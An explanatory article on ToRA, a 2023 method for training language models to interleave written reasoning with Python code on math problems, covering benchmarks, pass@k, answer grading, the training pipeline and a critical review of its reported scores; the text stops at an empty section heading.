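# Tool-integrated reasoning in mathematics: ToRA, its results, and how its answers are graded

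## Solving and scoring mathematics problems with language models

In tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), a language model, which is a system trained to continue text, solves a problem by alternating between written reasoning and computer code. An interpreter, usually for Python and isolated from the rest of the machine, runs each piece of code and returns the output. The model then uses that output to continue its solution. The method suits mathematics because most solutions need both an idea and some calculation, and an error in either can make the answer wrong.

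In *ToRA* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft trained openly available models to use tool-integrated reasoning (TIR). ToRA is short for Tool-integrated Reasoning Agents. Later researchers compared their own systems with ToRA, and many reused its grading code. A fair amount of what people believe about TIR therefore depends on a few test sets and on a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

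### The test sets

GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which 1,319 are reserved for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) paid people to write them, as described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person eats (six). Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The writers avoided templates, so most of the difficulty for a model is in working out what the problem is asking. The dataset's creators estimate that just under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so a perfect solver might score slightly below 100%.

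MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, and the test set has more hard problems than easy ones, with 437 at level 1 and 1,324 at level 5. To get a rough human benchmark, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors.

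In 2021, language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from those results and estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to reach 40%, a size nobody could build. By 2023, GPT-4 had scored 42.5%.

Many later papers report a score on MATH-500 instead of the full set of 5,000 test problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, which they had picked at random. The mix of subjects and levels stayed about the same, but scores on the smaller set are noisier. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 0.7 on the full set, so a two-point lead on MATH-500 may well be due to chance.

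Scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are noisier still, since each paper has only fifteen questions and one question moves the score by almost seven percentage points. The AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and its problems are rated level 5 in the MATH dataset. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes lucky guesses rare and marking easy.

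Scores from 2021 to 2023 do not describe current models, and tests have had to become much harder since then. According to the survey of earlier work in *CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of mathematicians' discussions of open problems, newer tests take their questions from research papers or consist of problems that experts wrote to be difficult for the best models. An old score on MATH is now useful mainly for comparing a method with others from the same year.

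### One problem in three formats

Take a small problem: the product of two consecutive positive integers is 7,832, and the task is to find the smaller one.

A model that reasons in text alone might write that the smaller number x satisfies x² + x − 7,832 = 0, so x = (−1 + √31,329)/2, and since the square root is 177, x = 88. A series of written steps like this is called a chain of thought (CoT). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such steps without any new training by putting eight worked solutions before the question for the model to imitate. PaLM, a large Google model, then solved 56.9% of GSM8K problems, up from 17.9%. The steps themselves seem to matter, because prompting the model to write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or to give its reasons after the answer, helped no more than prompting for the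 answer alone.

Calculation is the weak point, because nothing in the text stops the model from writing 173 for the square root and getting 86 for x. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from another Google model, LaMDA, and judged 46% of them correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a miscalculation or one missing step. The other 54% contained errors in understanding the problem or in coherence, which a calculator would not fix. Errors are more likely in long calculations. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, point out that if each addition has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of getting fifty in a row right is less than 1%. Text is also poorly suited to solving cubic or differential equations.

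Their remedy was to have the model write a program. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (for "program-aided language models"), proposed nearly the same thing at the same time. In these program-only methods the model writes one program, Python runs it, and the printed output normally counts as the answer. For the two integers the program could be:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve
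x = symbols('x')
print(solve(x*(x + 1) - 7832, x))
```

The first line loads SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. SymPy keeps √2 exact instead of converting it to a decimal as ordinary Python does. It can also simplify expressions, work with exact fractions and solve equations. Here it solves the whole quadratic, so the model doesn't have to compute the square root itself and risk an error.

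Writing programs instead of text improved accuracy moderately on ordinary problems. With the same model, OpenAI's Codex, Gao and colleagues got 65.6% on GSM8K from text and 72.0% from programs. They then made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Programs still solved about 61%, while text fell to about 20% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). In 16 of 25 cases that they compared by hand, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large numbers, so the errors came mostly from arithmetic. GSM-Hard is a good test of arithmetic but hardly tests good sense, since replacing a number can make a problem absurd, as in one where Jean has 30 lollipops and eats 8,714,250 of them.

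Better arithmetic does not explain the whole advantage of programs either. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the chain of thought and correcting its sums with an external calculator. That raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs. They attribute the shortfall to the calculator's rigid method of finding and replacing sums after the text is finished.

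The program above prints `[-89, 88]`, which doesn't answer the question because x must be positive. The program could have specified this in SymPy, but the model would have had to include the condition before seeing any output. Program-only methods generally have this problem. Gou and colleagues describe them as weak at planning, nuanced reasoning and handling errors. In one problem that Chen and colleagues discuss, the program correctly calculates that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer should be a clock time, which still requires converting 0.05 hours to three minutes and adding the result to 11 a.m. For such problems, Chen and colleagues gave the output back to the model to finish the solution in text. Running a program also doesn't check its premises. Among 198 answers marked wrong on a set of financial questions, 47% came from programs that assigned the wrong values to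 variables, 33% from programs with the wrong logic, and 15% from programs with both faults. The remaining 5% were actually correct.

The third format, TIR, combines the other two. For the two integers, the model first writes a rationale (call the smaller number x, set up the equation, let SymPy solve it) and then the same three lines of code. The interpreter returns `[-89, 88]`. The model then writes a second rationale, which rejects −89 because the integers must be positive and gives 88 as the final answer. If the code had crashed, the interpreter would have returned the error message, and the model could have tried again. The full record of rationales, programs and outputs is called a trajectory.

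Gao and colleagues mention that one could run a program piece by piece and feed the results back to the model, but for simplicity they ran everything once at the end. The loop has changed little since 2023. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle of reasoning, code and output, repeated over several turns until the model gives a final answer.

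### Fine-tuning, sampling and pass@k

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. It continues the model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes text like those examples more probable. The content of the examples matters a lot. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with full written solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems, but it solved only 5.2% when they trained it to give just the final answer. Gou and colleagues made ToRA by fine-tuning on trajectories.

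A trained model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should give the same solution each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. Sampling is useful because it gives different attempts at the same problem. Gao and colleagues sampled 40 programs for each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, which raised their score from 72.0% to 80.4%.

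Several attempts also allow a different kind of score. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. The measure comes from research on code generation, where "correct" means that a program passes its tests. Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy figure, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced a better estimate. The evaluator makes a larger number n of attempts at each problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes

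$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is right. There are six ways to pick two of the four, and three of those pairs include the right one, so pass@2 is 0.5. A tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.25)², which gives about 0.44. On average this shortcut comes out too low.

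Pass@k rises quickly with k. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts succeed, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 above 0.94. A high figure means that at least one attempt is likely to be correct, but the model and its users may not be able to tell which one. Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. One MATH problem asks for a letter from A to F, so a model that picks letters at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding the right one in six tries. Six random guesses would be very unlikely to succeed on an AIME problem, which has many more possible answers.

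### Scoring the final answer

These scores all depend on deciding whether each attempt is correct. Because checking thousands of attempts by hand is tedious, researchers usually ignore the working and check only the final answer, in two steps.

The first step is answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in the model's output. MATH made this fairly easy because its reference solutions put the final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, which draws a frame around it. If a model follows the same convention, a program can find its answer by looking for the command. ToRA stops when it has written a boxed answer. A model that solves the problem but omits the box may get no credit, depending on what else the extraction code looks for.

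The second step, the equivalence check, determines whether the extracted answer means the same as the reference answer. Comparing the two strings character by character would be far too strict, so Hendrycks and colleagues ignored spaces, made units optional, treated 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and allowed the factors of a polynomial in any order. They thought these rules covered nearly all the variation that occurs in practice, which was probably fair for models trained to imitate MATH's own solutions but less so for models that learned their notation elsewhere.

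The grader, the code that compares a model's answer with the reference answer, can mark a correct answer wrong or an incorrect answer right. Suppose the reference answer is √2/2 and the model writes 1/√2. The two are equal, but a grader that only tidies up and compares strings will mark the answer wrong, which is a false negative. A grader that passes both expressions to SymPy can find that their difference is zero. Gou and colleagues used SymPy to parse expressions, but when they checked 100 of ToRA's failures on MATH by hand, 5 were correct answers.

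Lenient grading causes the opposite error, a false positive, when it marks a wrong answer correct. For one set of financial questions, Chen and colleagues accepted text answers within a relative tolerance of 0.001, because models could not do precise arithmetic in text. That tolerance is reasonable for a growth rate, but for a counting problem whose answer is 5,000, it would accept 5,004. AIME avoids most of these difficulties because its answers are integers, so a grader can check for an exact match.

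Some authors, including Cobbe and colleagues, use "false positive" differently, to mean a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. A better equivalence check cannot catch these solutions, because their final answers are right. They seem to have been uncommon on grade-school problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions with correct answers and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence.

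## How ToRA solves a problem and how it was trained

ToRA is a language model paired with an ordinary script that runs the model's code and adds the output to the text. Gou and colleagues first ran this loop with GPT-4 to collect solutions for training. They then trained their own smaller models to imitate those solutions and ran the same loop with them.

### The inference loop

A full round consists of a rationale r, a program a and the program's output o. Let q be the problem, p a prompt that comes before it, and τ the trajectory so far. The procedure is then:

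```
τ = empty text
repeat up to three times:
    r = the rationale the model writes, given p, q and τ
    if r contains a boxed answer:
        return τ + r
    a = the program the model writes, given p, q, τ and r
    o = the output of running a
    τ = τ + r + a + o
return τ
```

The plus sign joins pieces of text end to end. In probability notation, the rationale in round i is a draw from the model's distribution over possible continuations,

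$$r_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid p + q + \tau_{i-1})$$

and the program is a draw from the same model with the new rationale added to what it has read:

$$a_i \sim P(\,\cdot \mid p + q + \tau_{i-1} + r_i)$$

Because τ keeps growing, the model's input at each step includes all its earlier programs and their outputs. A successful trajectory with n rationales has the form r₁a₁o₁ … rₙ₋₁aₙ₋₁oₙ₋₁rₙ, where the last rationale contains the boxed answer.

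The model writes the rationale and the program together without stopping, although the procedure lists them as separate steps. After finishing the code, it starts a new block with a label for output. The script stops the model at that label, runs the code and fills in the real output. Otherwise, the model would keep writing and make up an output.

*math eval*, a later evaluation script with the same kind of loop, runs a program when the model stops only if the new text ends with a finished block of code and doesn't contain the word "boxed". Otherwise the attempt ends, even if the model hasn't given an answer. The script allows four rounds, one more than ToRA.

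The limit of three seldom matters, because ToRA averaged only 1.02 rounds per problem, as Gou and colleagues report on their project page. When a problem reaches the limit, the loop stops after the third program's output, so the model can't comment on that output or correct it. In one failed attempt at a question about a graph, all three programs crashed, and the last error message went to the grader as ToRA's answer.

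The stopping rule also checks only that there is a box. It does not check what is in it. One problem asks for the infinite sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{k+2}{k!+(k+1)!+(k+2)!}$$

SymPy returned the sum unevaluated. ToRA then wrote that the sum has no simple form and gave the original expression as its boxed answer. Each term equals 1/(k+1)! − 1/(k+2)!, so neighbouring terms cancel and the total is 1/2. The boxed expression does equal 1/2, but it only repeats the question. Gou and colleagues list this attempt among ToRA's successes, as an example of a rationale that finalizes an answer.

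### Converting a point to spherical coordinates

The prompt that Gou and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 contains a better example of what the final rationale can do. The problem asks for the spherical coordinates (ρ, θ, φ) of the point whose rectangular coordinates are (0, −3√3, 3). ρ is the distance from the origin, θ is the angle around the vertical axis, and φ is the angle down from that axis. The problem requires θ to be at least 0 and less than 2π.

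The first rationale gives the conversion formulas: ρ = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = arctan(y/x) and φ = arccos(z/ρ). A program then applies them. In shortened form it is:

```python
from sympy import sqrt, atan2, acos
x, y, z = 0, -3*sqrt(3), 3
distance = sqrt(x*x + y*y + z*z)
print((distance, atan2(y, x), acos(z/distance)))
```

The interpreter returns `(6, -pi/2, pi/3)`. The distance is 6, the square root of 0 + 27 + 9, and φ is π/3 because its cosine is 3/6. The rationale's formula, arctan(y/x), would divide by zero because x is 0. The code instead uses `atan2`, which takes y and x separately and correctly gives −π/2.

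That angle points in the right direction but is outside the required range. In the second rationale, the model notes this, adds 2π, and gives the boxed answer (6, 3π/2, π/3). In the notation above, the trajectory is r₁a₁o₁r₂, with one program and two rationales.

Most of ToRA's solutions have this shape, with one program and a short ending. The rare second round is useful when the output shows that the approach was wrong. Gou and colleagues give an example in which the difference between two perfect squares is 133 and the task is to find the smallest possible sum of the two squares. ToRA wrote the squares as (a + b)² and (a − b)² and had SymPy solve for b, but it did not tell SymPy that the numbers had to be whole. The program ran without an error and returned a formula that still contained a:

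$$\left(a - \frac{133}{4a}\right)^2 + \left(a + \frac{133}{4a}\right)^2$$

In the next rationale, the model wrote that the solution was incorrect and instead factored the difference of squares x² − y² into (x + y)(x − y). The only ways to factor 133 are 133 × 1 and 19 × 7, which give the pairs 67 and 66, or 13 and 6. The smaller pair gives 169 + 36 = 205. The second program only had to add the two squares. The mathematics that solved the problem is all in the rationale, and the interpreter helped mainly by returning an output that was plainly not an answer.

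### The training corpus

In 2023 smaller open models did not reliably write in this format, and existing mathematics datasets were not suitable for teaching it because their solutions were in text or in code. Gou and colleagues needed solutions in which a model also reads the output of its code and responds to it, so they had GPT-4 write such solutions for the training problems of GSM8K and MATH.

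GPT-4's output format was somewhat chaotic when it was given only instructions, so the prompt combines a few rules with worked examples. The rules require functions that take no arguments and a boxed final result without units. They also require exact values, with fractions and π kept in SymPy's symbolic form and square roots simplified but not converted to decimals. These rules help with scoring as well as mathematics, since MATH's reference answers are mostly exact expressions in the same notation.

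The coordinate problem is the first of four worked examples. The others are a sum in binary, a projection matrix and an inequality. The parts of a round can vary a lot in length. The matrix example has no opening rationale and starts with code. In the inequality example, the last rationale only translates SymPy's `Union(Interval.open(-oo, -5), Interval.open(-5, 5))` into standard notation, (−∞, −5) ∪ (−5, 5).

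GPT-4 first attempted every training problem once with greedy decoding, with a limit of three rounds. It correctly answered 94.4% of the GSM8K problems and 64.3% of the MATH problems. For each problem it missed, Gou and colleagues drew ten more attempts by nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. They kept up to four correct trajectories per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct trajectory rose to 98.2% on GSM8K and 83.1% on MATH. The extra attempts recovered about 1,400 of the roughly 2,700 problems GPT-4 had missed among MATH's 7,500 training problems.

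The result was ToRA-Corpus, with 7,657 trajectories for GSM8K and 7,881 for MATH, or 15,538 in all. It covers 97.7% of MATH problems at difficulty level 1 but only 68.0% at level 5. By subject, coverage ranges from 96.3% in algebra to 58.9% in geometry.

Each trajectory had to reach the correct answer without any of its programs crashing. Gou and colleagues added the second condition so that the model would not learn faulty intermediate steps. But it also removed every case in which GPT-4 got an error message, fixed its code and solved the problem, and those cases would probably have helped teach the model to recover from a crash. A trajectory like the one about 133 would still pass, because its first program was useless but ran without an error.

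Neither condition covers the reasoning. One problem ToRA solved asks where the function 1/(|x² − 6x + 8| + |x² + x − 6|) is undefined. The model correctly looks for values that make both quadratics zero, and its program returns the right answer, 2. But it also writes that a quadratic equation has real roots unless it is identically zero, which is false because x² + 1 = 0 has none. A training trajectory with the same mistake would have passed the filter.

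Before they tried sampling, Gou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the human-written solutions from MATH as hints for the problems it had missed. They hoped it would turn these solutions into trajectories with code. But GPT-4 tended to copy the hint and ignore the output of its programs, especially when the two disagreed. Such trajectories would have been bad training data even when their answers were right, because they would have taught the model to ignore the interpreter's output, and the format depends on the model reading it. Gou and colleagues dropped the hints and left the human solutions for later work.

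The corpus was small for its time. Gou and colleagues compare it with the more than 96,000 examples used to train WizardMath, a text-only model, and the 260,000 in MathInstruct, a dataset that includes programs. Neither dataset interleaved text with code and its output. Gou and colleagues released all the ToRA models in October 2023, along with their training scripts and some example data, but in May 2024 the full corpus was still under internal review at Microsoft and unavailable to other researchers.

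### Imitation learning

Gou and colleagues fine-tuned two families of open models from Meta, LLaMA-2 and CodeLLaMA. LLaMA-2 is a general language model, and CodeLLaMA is a version of it with further training on code. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models are called ToRA and have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuned CodeLLaMA models are called ToRA-Code and have 7, 13 or 34 billion.

The first training stage, imitation learning, is fine-tuning on GPT-4's trajectories. In slightly different notation from that of Gou and colleagues, it minimizes the total penalty

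$$L(M) = \sum_{(q,\,\tau)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \bigl[ -\log P_M(r_{i+1}\, a_{i+1} \mid q,\; r_1 a_1 o_1 \ldots r_i a_i o_i) \bigr]$$

The outer sum runs over all problems q and their trajectories τ, and the inner sum runs over the rounds of one trajectory. Each term is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model M assigns to the next rationale and program, given the problem and everything up to the latest output. The penalty is zero when the probability is 100%, about 0.1 when it is 90%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the total, L, as small as possible.

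The model is trained to generate the text on the left of the vertical bar, given the text on the right. Rationales and programs appear on both sides because the model generates them and then uses them as context for later steps. Outputs appear only on the right. In the coordinate example, training penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the conversion formulas, the code or the final correction, but not for failing to predict `(6, -pi/2, pi/3)`, which the model has to read to write the correction.

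Leaving the outputs out makes sense because the interpreter produces them, and predicting them would mean doing the calculation that the code is there to do. A model that has practiced writing plausible outputs might also rely more on its own guesses.

The published formula seems to contain a mistake. Its inner sum starts at i = 1, so the first term is the probability of r₂a₂, and the sum omits the opening rationale and program. In the coordinate example, the model would learn only the last step, where it adds 2π. The sum should almost certainly start at i = 0, with only the problem to the right of the bar. The trained models' behavior supports this reading, because they begin their solutions in the correct format without a prompt. For them, p in the loop is empty, so they don't use the instructions and four worked examples that GPT-4 needed.

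### Output space shaping

ToRA-Corpus contains a single solution for most problems. But a problem usually has several good solutions, and a model trained on only one may handle the others badly when it attempts them during a test. Gou and colleagues call the range of solutions a model tends to produce its output space. Their second training stage, output space shaping, is meant to widen that range and reduce the misuse of tools.

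Gou and colleagues generated the extra solutions by sampling 64 trajectories for every training problem from the CodeLLaMA models that had been through imitation learning. With about 15,000 problems, that is at least 950,000 attempts. They removed the many duplicates and wrong attempts, along with any that had tool errors, which left 233,000 trajectories.

The wrong attempts were useful too. Gou and colleagues observed that most of them start well and go wrong partway through, so the early part can be the beginning of a correct solution. The difficulty is finding the place where the error occurs. Their method avoids having to find it, by trying every possible place:

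1. Split the wrong trajectory into its lines, l₁ to lₘ.
2. For each line number j, keep lines l₁ to lⱼ and discard the rest.
3. Let a stronger model, the teacher, complete the solution from there with greedy decoding, running code as usual.
4. Keep the completed trajectories that turn out to be valid.

In the earlier problem, two consecutive positive integers have a product of 7,832. Suppose the student model sets up the right equation, writes the right program and gets `[-89, 88]`, but then answers −89 because it is the smaller number in the list. If the attempt is cut just after the output, the teacher model can reject −89 and finish with 88. If it is cut earlier, after the equation, the teacher might write a different program that allows only positive solutions. One failed attempt can therefore produce several corrected trajectories, each beginning with text the student wrote. If the cut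 comes after the mistake, the teacher has to correct it, or the completion fails and is discarded.

This procedure produced another 69,000 trajectories. It takes a lot of computing, since a wrong attempt of 30 lines can require 30 completions. People don't have to judge where the reasoning failed, but every problem needs a reference answer to identify the valid completions.

The teacher was always the 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA after imitation learning on ToRA-Corpus. It was considerably stronger than the 7-billion-parameter model, but for ToRA-Code-34B it was the same model at an earlier stage, and for ToRA-70B it was a model about half the size. GPT-4 took no part in shaping. Any benefit the larger models got from shaping must therefore have come from greater variety in the examples or from the selection of correct ones, not from copying a bigger model.

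From the 302,000 new trajectories, Gou and colleagues randomly picked up to four per problem and merged them with ToRA-Corpus, which gave a final training set of 69,000. (The number of corrected trajectories is also 69,000, by coincidence.) Subtracting the 15,538 trajectories in ToRA-Corpus leaves about 53,500 new ones, or roughly 3.6 per problem, so most problems must have had the full four. The team trained every ToRA model on this set, including the LLaMA-2 versions, although the new trajectories had all come from CodeLLaMA.

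Gou and colleagues went through the data three times in batches of 128 trajectories, making only about 1,600 parameter updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10⁻⁵ for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the others. Shaping added about four percentage points on MATH over imitation learning alone.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods that Gou and colleagues compared ToRA with, had already sampled text solutions from a model and kept the correct ones. ToRA's repair of wrong attempts is more distinctive, and researchers have returned to the idea since, even as many projects moved from imitation to training by reward. In January 2026, *Guided by Trajectories* introduced AutoTraj, which combines repairing tool-use trajectories with rewarding good ones. For fine-tuning, AutoTraj generates several candidate trajectories for each question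 and evaluates them on more than one dimension. The paper criticizes existing methods for learning from too narrow a selection of trajectories and from rewards that depend only on the outcome. A similar objection applies to ToRA's filter, which selects attempts by whether they are correct.

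## What ToRA scored in 2023 and where it failed

Gou and colleagues tested six ToRA models on MATH, GSM8K and eight datasets not used for training. Each model attempted each problem once, with greedy decoding and no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, with WizardMath (a text-only model from the same year) and GPT-4 for comparison.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | Average, all datasets |
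|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA-7B | 40.1 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
| ToRA-Code-7B | 44.6 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| ToRA-13B | 43.0 | 72.7 | 65.9 |
| ToRA-Code-13B | 48.1 | 75.8 | 71.3 |
| ToRA-Code-34B | 50.8 | 80.7 | 74.8 |
| ToRA-70B | 49.7 | 84.3 | 76.9 |
| WizardMath-70B | 22.7 | 81.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4, text | 42.5 | 92.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4, program-only | 51.8 | 94.2 | 86.4 |

ToRA-Code-34B was the first open model to pass 50% on MATH, with a score of 50.8%. It cleared 50% by 40 problems out of 5,000, or about one standard error. The version that Gou and colleagues released scores a similar 51.0% with their published code.

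Starting from CodeLLaMA instead of LLaMA-2 raised MATH scores by about five points at the same model size. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA model slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model on MATH, though not on GSM8K or on average. In the abstract, Gou and colleagues credit the 44.6% MATH score to "ToRA-7B", but it belongs to ToRA-Code-7B. The 7B model that started from plain LLaMA-2 scored 40.1%.

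In the results that Gou and colleagues posted with their code, sampling 50 attempts per problem and taking the most common answer raised ToRA-Code-7B's MATH score from 44.6% to 52.5% and ToRA-Code-34B's from 51.0% to 60.0%. This took roughly fifty times as much computation.

ToRA-70B beat WizardMath-70B by 27.0 points on MATH but by only 2.7 on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy enough to do in text. Using code can even lower scores on simple problems. When Gou and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to write programs instead of text, its score fell from 80.8% to 78.6% on GSM8K but rose from 35.5% to 38.7% on MATH.

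### The eight other datasets

The datasets ToRA had not trained on are mostly easier than MATH. GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. SVAMP and ASDiv contain short word problems, and TabMWP asks questions about tables. The other four (SingleEq, SingleOp, AddSub and MultiArith) contain basic arithmetic problems, such as how many bottle caps are left in a jar of 87 after Rachel removes 47. Gou and colleagues average these four into one figure, so their average over "10 tasks" is the mean of seven numbers.

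ToRA-70B solved 67.2% of GSM-Hard, 82.7% of SVAMP, 86.8% of ASDiv, 74.0% of TabMWP and 93.8% of the basic arithmetic problems. The arithmetic score is weak evidence that the training helped, because LLaMA-2-70B already solved 92.4% with text prompts alone. GSM-Hard is a weak test of new material, because its questions have the same wording as GSM8K's test questions.

TabMWP is more informative, because neither training set consists of questions about tables. WizardMath-70B solved 49.8% of it, less than the 57.5% LLaMA-2-70B solved before any mathematical training. Gou and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning on text solutions harms performance on unfamiliar problems, while ToRA's training carries over to them. That seems right for the 70B model, but the smaller models' results are less convincing. ToRA-7B solved 42.4% of TabMWP and ToRA-13B solved 47.2%, while CodeLLaMA models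 of the same sizes solved 47.3% and 59.5% when only prompted to write programs.

The abstract also reports average improvements of 13 to 19 points over earlier open models. The comparison model is WizardMath at 70 billion parameters and CodeLLaMA with program-only prompts at the three smaller sizes. CodeLLaMA had no special training in mathematics, so ToRA's lead at those sizes partly reflects its training on thousands of GSM8K and MATH problems.

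### GPT-4 in three formats

GPT-4 solved 42.5% of MATH problems with text-only prompts, 51.8% with program-only prompts and 61.6% with ToRA's format. The main results include only the first two scores, and the third appears in a later comparison of formats and in an appendix.

In the abstract, Gou and colleagues write that their 34B model "is competitive with GPT-4 solving problems with programs". This is accurate, since the difference between ToRA-Code-34B's 50.8% and GPT-4's 51.8% is within chance. But ToRA could write a plan before its program and read the output afterwards, while GPT-4 had to answer with a single program. When GPT-4 worked the same way as ToRA, it scored 61.6%, which is the fairest figure to compare and is 10.8 points above ToRA-Code-34B. Even this comparison favors ToRA somewhat, because it had trained on tens of thousands of solutions in the format, while GPT-4 had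 only a few examples in its prompt.

The gap is nearly the same when both models write only programs. Gou and colleagues trained a version of ToRA-Code-34B that wrote no rationales, and it solved 41.9% of MATH, 9.9 points below GPT-4's program-only score. GPT-4 was therefore about ten points better in either format, and ToRA matched GPT-4's program-only score only by using the better format, which includes rationales.

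The scores by subject show that the tie was also an average of large differences:

| Subject | ToRA-Code-34B | GPT-4, program-only | GPT-4, ToRA's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate algebra | 38.9 | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Precalculus | 34.6 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| Geometry | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Number theory | 57.8 | 58.7 | 68.9 |
| Counting and probability | 41.4 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Prealgebra | 63.7 | 73.9 | 82.2 |
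| Algebra | 67.7 | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| All of MATH | 50.8 | 51.8 | 61.6 |

ToRA came close to GPT-4's best scores in intermediate algebra and precalculus. These subjects are hard for people, but SymPy can do much of the manipulation once the model has written the equation. ToRA was furthest behind in counting and probability (by 25.9 points) and prealgebra (by 18.5), probably because the hard part of those problems is working out what the question describes, which the smaller model has to do without the interpreter's help.

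Gou and colleagues took the text score of 42.5% from an earlier study of GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, but measured the other two scores themselves. The difference between 42.5% and 51.8% may therefore partly reflect a different prompt or grader.

### The comparison with WizardMath

ToRA-Code-7B also beat WizardMath-70B, the best open model at the time, by 22 points on MATH with a tenth of the parameters. WizardMath used no tools, but that was only one of several differences between the two models.

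In *WizardMath*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2023) started with LLaMA-2 and about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. An early version of their WizardLM-70B model wrote step-by-step solutions, and they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the correct ones. They then had models rewrite the problems into easier and harder ones over eight rounds, which produced 96,000 problems. Finally, they trained WizardMath by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The reward depended partly on the quality of the problem and partly on whether ChatGPT judged each step of the solution to be correct.

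ToRA therefore differed in its training data and method as well as in having an interpreter. It also had a better teacher model, since GPT-4 wrote its first set of solutions. ToRA-Code-7B had the further advantage of CodeLLaMA's extra training on code.

ToRA-70B and WizardMath-70B both started from LLaMA-2-70B, but ToRA-70B scored 27 points higher on MATH, so CodeLLaMA's code training can't be the main reason for ToRA's lead. Tools clearly help by themselves, because CodeLLaMA-34B solved 23.9% of MATH with program-only prompts and no mathematical fine-tuning, slightly more than WizardMath-70B.

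The teacher, GPT-4, is harder to rule out as the source of ToRA's gains, because Gou and colleagues did not train a model on text solutions that GPT-4 had written for the same problems. The closest comparison in their results is Platypus-2, a text-only model trained partly on data from GPT-4. Its 70B version scored 15.0% on MATH, which suggests that GPT-4's help was not enough without tools. This is weak evidence, though, because Platypus-2's training data were a mixture from eleven datasets.

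WizardMath-70B also has two different scores in the ToRA paper, 22.7% in the main results and 24.1% in the breakdown by subject. Luo and colleagues published the first. The second probably comes from a new run or a new grading by Gou and colleagues, although neither paper explains the difference. All seven subject scores are higher in the ToRA paper than in Luo and colleagues' paper, including intermediate algebra (9.1% instead of 7.1%) and algebra (35.0% instead of 33.3%). The smaller models' scores are also higher, at 11.2% instead of 10.7% and 15.0% instead of 14.0%. Luo and colleagues published subject scores only for the 70B model, so Gou and colleagues would have had to produce the others.

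Scores rose in every subject and at every model size, which suggests a systematic cause rather than chance. A more lenient grader would have this effect, and a different prompt might too. Using WizardMath-70B's higher score reduces ToRA-Code-7B's lead over it from 21.9 points to 20.5. This hardly changes the conclusion, but the 1.4-point difference is larger than the gap between ToRA-Code-34B and GPT-4's program-only score.

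### Separating format, rationales and shaping

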